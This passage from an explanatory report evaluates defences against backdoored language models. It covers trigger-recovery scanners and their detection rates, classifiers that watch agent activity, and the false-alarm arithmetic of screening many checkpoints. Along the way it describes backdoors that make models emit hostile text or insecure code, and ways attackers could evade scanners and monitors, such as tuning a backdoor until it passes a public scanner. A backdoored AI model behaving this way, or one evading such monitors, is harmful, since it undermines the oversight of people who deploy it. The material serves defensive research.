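A candidate with a lower $L$ is more suspicious, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights that the researchers choose. Attention determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend strongly to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when the trigger forces the model towards one response. The last term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is present.

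The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors. This tolerance varied between models, however, and an attacker could reduce it by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

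### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The trigger made 41 of the models repeat a fixed hostile sentence. In the other six, the trigger was a line giving a certain year, and it made the model write insecure code. On prompts without the trigger, 35 of the 41 never produced the hostile sentence, so they would have passed an ordinary test.

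| Payload | Model | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models, 7B and 13B | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 of 3 |

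The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence models, or 88%. In three of the five it missed, it picked out part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although it came close on one because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made that model's answers unusually alike. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no alarms on them. The published results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed sentences, so the false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test is unknown.

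The experiment's conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-sentence models contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The trigger also came at the start of the user's message, directly after the markers that the scanner supplies in its first step.

The paper's claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. The scanner can collect candidates without it, but the researchers used different score weights and final tests for the two payloads. For the fixed sentence, the scanner checked whether a candidate made the answers to 24 unrelated questions suspiciously similar. For insecure code, it used CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw, and flagged the model if a candidate more than doubled the share of flawed answers.

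The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through a provider's interface. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Would it find a family of file paths?

The scanner's published tests used only fixed strings as triggers, so we can only infer how well it would detect Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger. It might work because all of those paths contain the target company's name, which could appear among the recurring pieces if the model reproduced enough of the poisoned text.

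But the model may not reproduce that text, which was a tiny share of its pretraining data and was followed by a large amount of clean training. A prompt that imitates the start of a chat seems unlikely to elicit it. The trigger in Kerkoporta was also far from the start of a user's message, because the agent came across it in material it read during a task.

The final test could fail too, because its questions ask for things like the capital of France, whereas the file-path backdoor was tested on requests to set up a system. A backdoored model might give the right capital even with the trigger in front of the question, and the scanner would then clear it.

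*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some evidence on triggers that aren't fixed strings. The researchers built a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise, then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested waiting for the trigger to appear in the model's output, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step could easily find nothing.

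*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested its length-based triggers against BAIT, a scanner that looks for the payload instead of the trigger. BAIT found either nothing or an unrelated string. Microsoft's scanner would probably miss these triggers too, because it searches for recurring text.

The scanner caught five of the six insecure-code models, which is some direct evidence that it can work on payloads that vary. It could do so because CodeQL can measure insecure code. For a coding agent, a defender could run each candidate in a sealed environment and count unexpected commands and network connections. That would cover many payloads, but not a slightly biased summary or a flaw that CodeQL doesn't recognise.

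A company can also avoid the weak first step by adding its own name, folder names and internal web addresses to the candidate triggers and testing them in realistic tasks.

Other researchers are trying to recover triggers defined by meaning rather than by a specific string. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the payload, and they search inside the model for the situation that causes it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger.

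### Watching what an agent does

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still notice when it activates the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to predict when the model was about to misbehave. The classifier achieved an AUC above 0.99 without examples of the trigger. However, an attacker who knows about such a classifier could train the model to evade it.

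Reese and colleagues tried similar classifiers on TrojAI's language models, but trained them on examples with the real trigger. The classifiers' average AUC was 0.998 when the model had learned to produce the payload immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the payload could come later. An agent that waits several steps before acting might therefore be harder to catch.

A defender who can't see inside the model can still examine records of the agent's actions. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 such records from agents running on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Half of the records contained an attack. Sanna reduced each record to 51 measurements, such as how long steps took, which tools the agent called, in what order, and how much data went in and out, then trained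 a classifier to distinguish the attacks from normal records.

| How the detector was trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| On one model, tested on the same model | 92.7% |
| On one model, tested on the other five | 49.2% |
| Majority vote of six single-model detectors | 62.8% |
| On all six models together | 89.8% |
| On all six, and told which model it was watching | 90.6% |

Since half of the records contained attacks, 49.2% is no better than guessing. A company that changed its agent's model and kept the old detector could lose its protection without noticing. Sanna recommends giving the detector the identity of the model it monitors, but this added less than a percentage point. Most of the improvement came from training on all six models.

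Delays between steps and the amount of output were among the measurements that varied most between models. The timing differences may come partly from the providers' servers, because each model ran on different hardware. If so, a detector could also fail when a provider moves the same model to faster machines.

None of the attacks involved a backdoor in a model's weights. The study simulated poisoned training data by putting malicious examples in the agent's context, and in the other attack it replaced the agent's tools with versions that sent data elsewhere. Sanna also checked that every attack record differed measurably from normal behaviour before including it, so the test left out the quiet attacks that an APT would prefer. The 92.7% is therefore best understood as the accuracy for attacks that noticeably change an agent's behaviour.

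Even a perfect detector of this kind would catch a backdoor only after its trigger had appeared. That could still be early enough if the harness held risky actions until the check finished. The harness could do the same with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning for the kind of clue found in Kerkoporta.

### Why most alerts would be false

About half of the models in TrojAI's tests had backdoors, and half of the records in Sanna's tests contained attacks. Backdoors are presumably much rarer in practice, which makes each alert less likely to be correct.

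As an illustration, suppose that 1 checkpoint in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a scanner catches 90% of poisoned checkpoints and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real share of poisoned checkpoints. If a site scans a million checkpoints, the results are:

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

The chance that a flagged checkpoint is really poisoned is under 1%:

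$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

The false-alarm rate matters most. Catching all 100 poisoned checkpoints would raise the share of flagged checkpoints that are poisoned to only about 1%, while cutting false alarms to 0.01% would raise it to about 47%. But to show that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below even 1%, researchers would have to test it on about 300 clean models without a single alarm. Microsoft's test included 13.

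The same problem affects run-time monitoring. Sanna gives the example of a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 100 are backdoored. The detector would catch 93 of those and wrongly flag about 703 normal sessions. Somebody would have to review nearly 800 flagged sessions a day, and only about 12% of them would be backdoored.

### Using a scanner as a first filter

The scanner in the million-checkpoint example is still useful. It reduces the number of checkpoints that need a closer look from a million to about 10,000, including 90 of the 100 poisoned ones. A flagged checkpoint is about 89 times as likely to be poisoned as one chosen at random.

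A second check can then be slower and more expensive. If it had the same error rates as the first scanner and its mistakes were unrelated, 81 poisoned checkpoints and about 100 clean ones would remain, so about 45% of the alerts would be correct. Two scanners that look for the same signs would do worse. In TrojAI, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

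Microsoft's scanner makes the second check easier than a detector that only reports unusual weights, because it returns a candidate trigger along with its verdict. An analyst can put the candidate into realistic tasks and see whether the model does anything harmful.

The share of scanned checkpoints that are poisoned also depends on which ones a company scans. If it scans only those from unknown publishers, and 1 in 100 of them is poisoned, about 48% of the same scanner's alerts are correct. But a company can't assume the share is high. Reese and colleagues report that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attacks.

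A clean result is less reassuring when the attacker is patient, because someone who knows how a scanner works can run it before publishing a checkpoint and adjust the backdoor until the checkpoint passes. The 90% in the example would not apply to that attacker. A site that hosts models could make this harder by keeping some of its test prompts and scoring rules secret, as NIST did with its test models.
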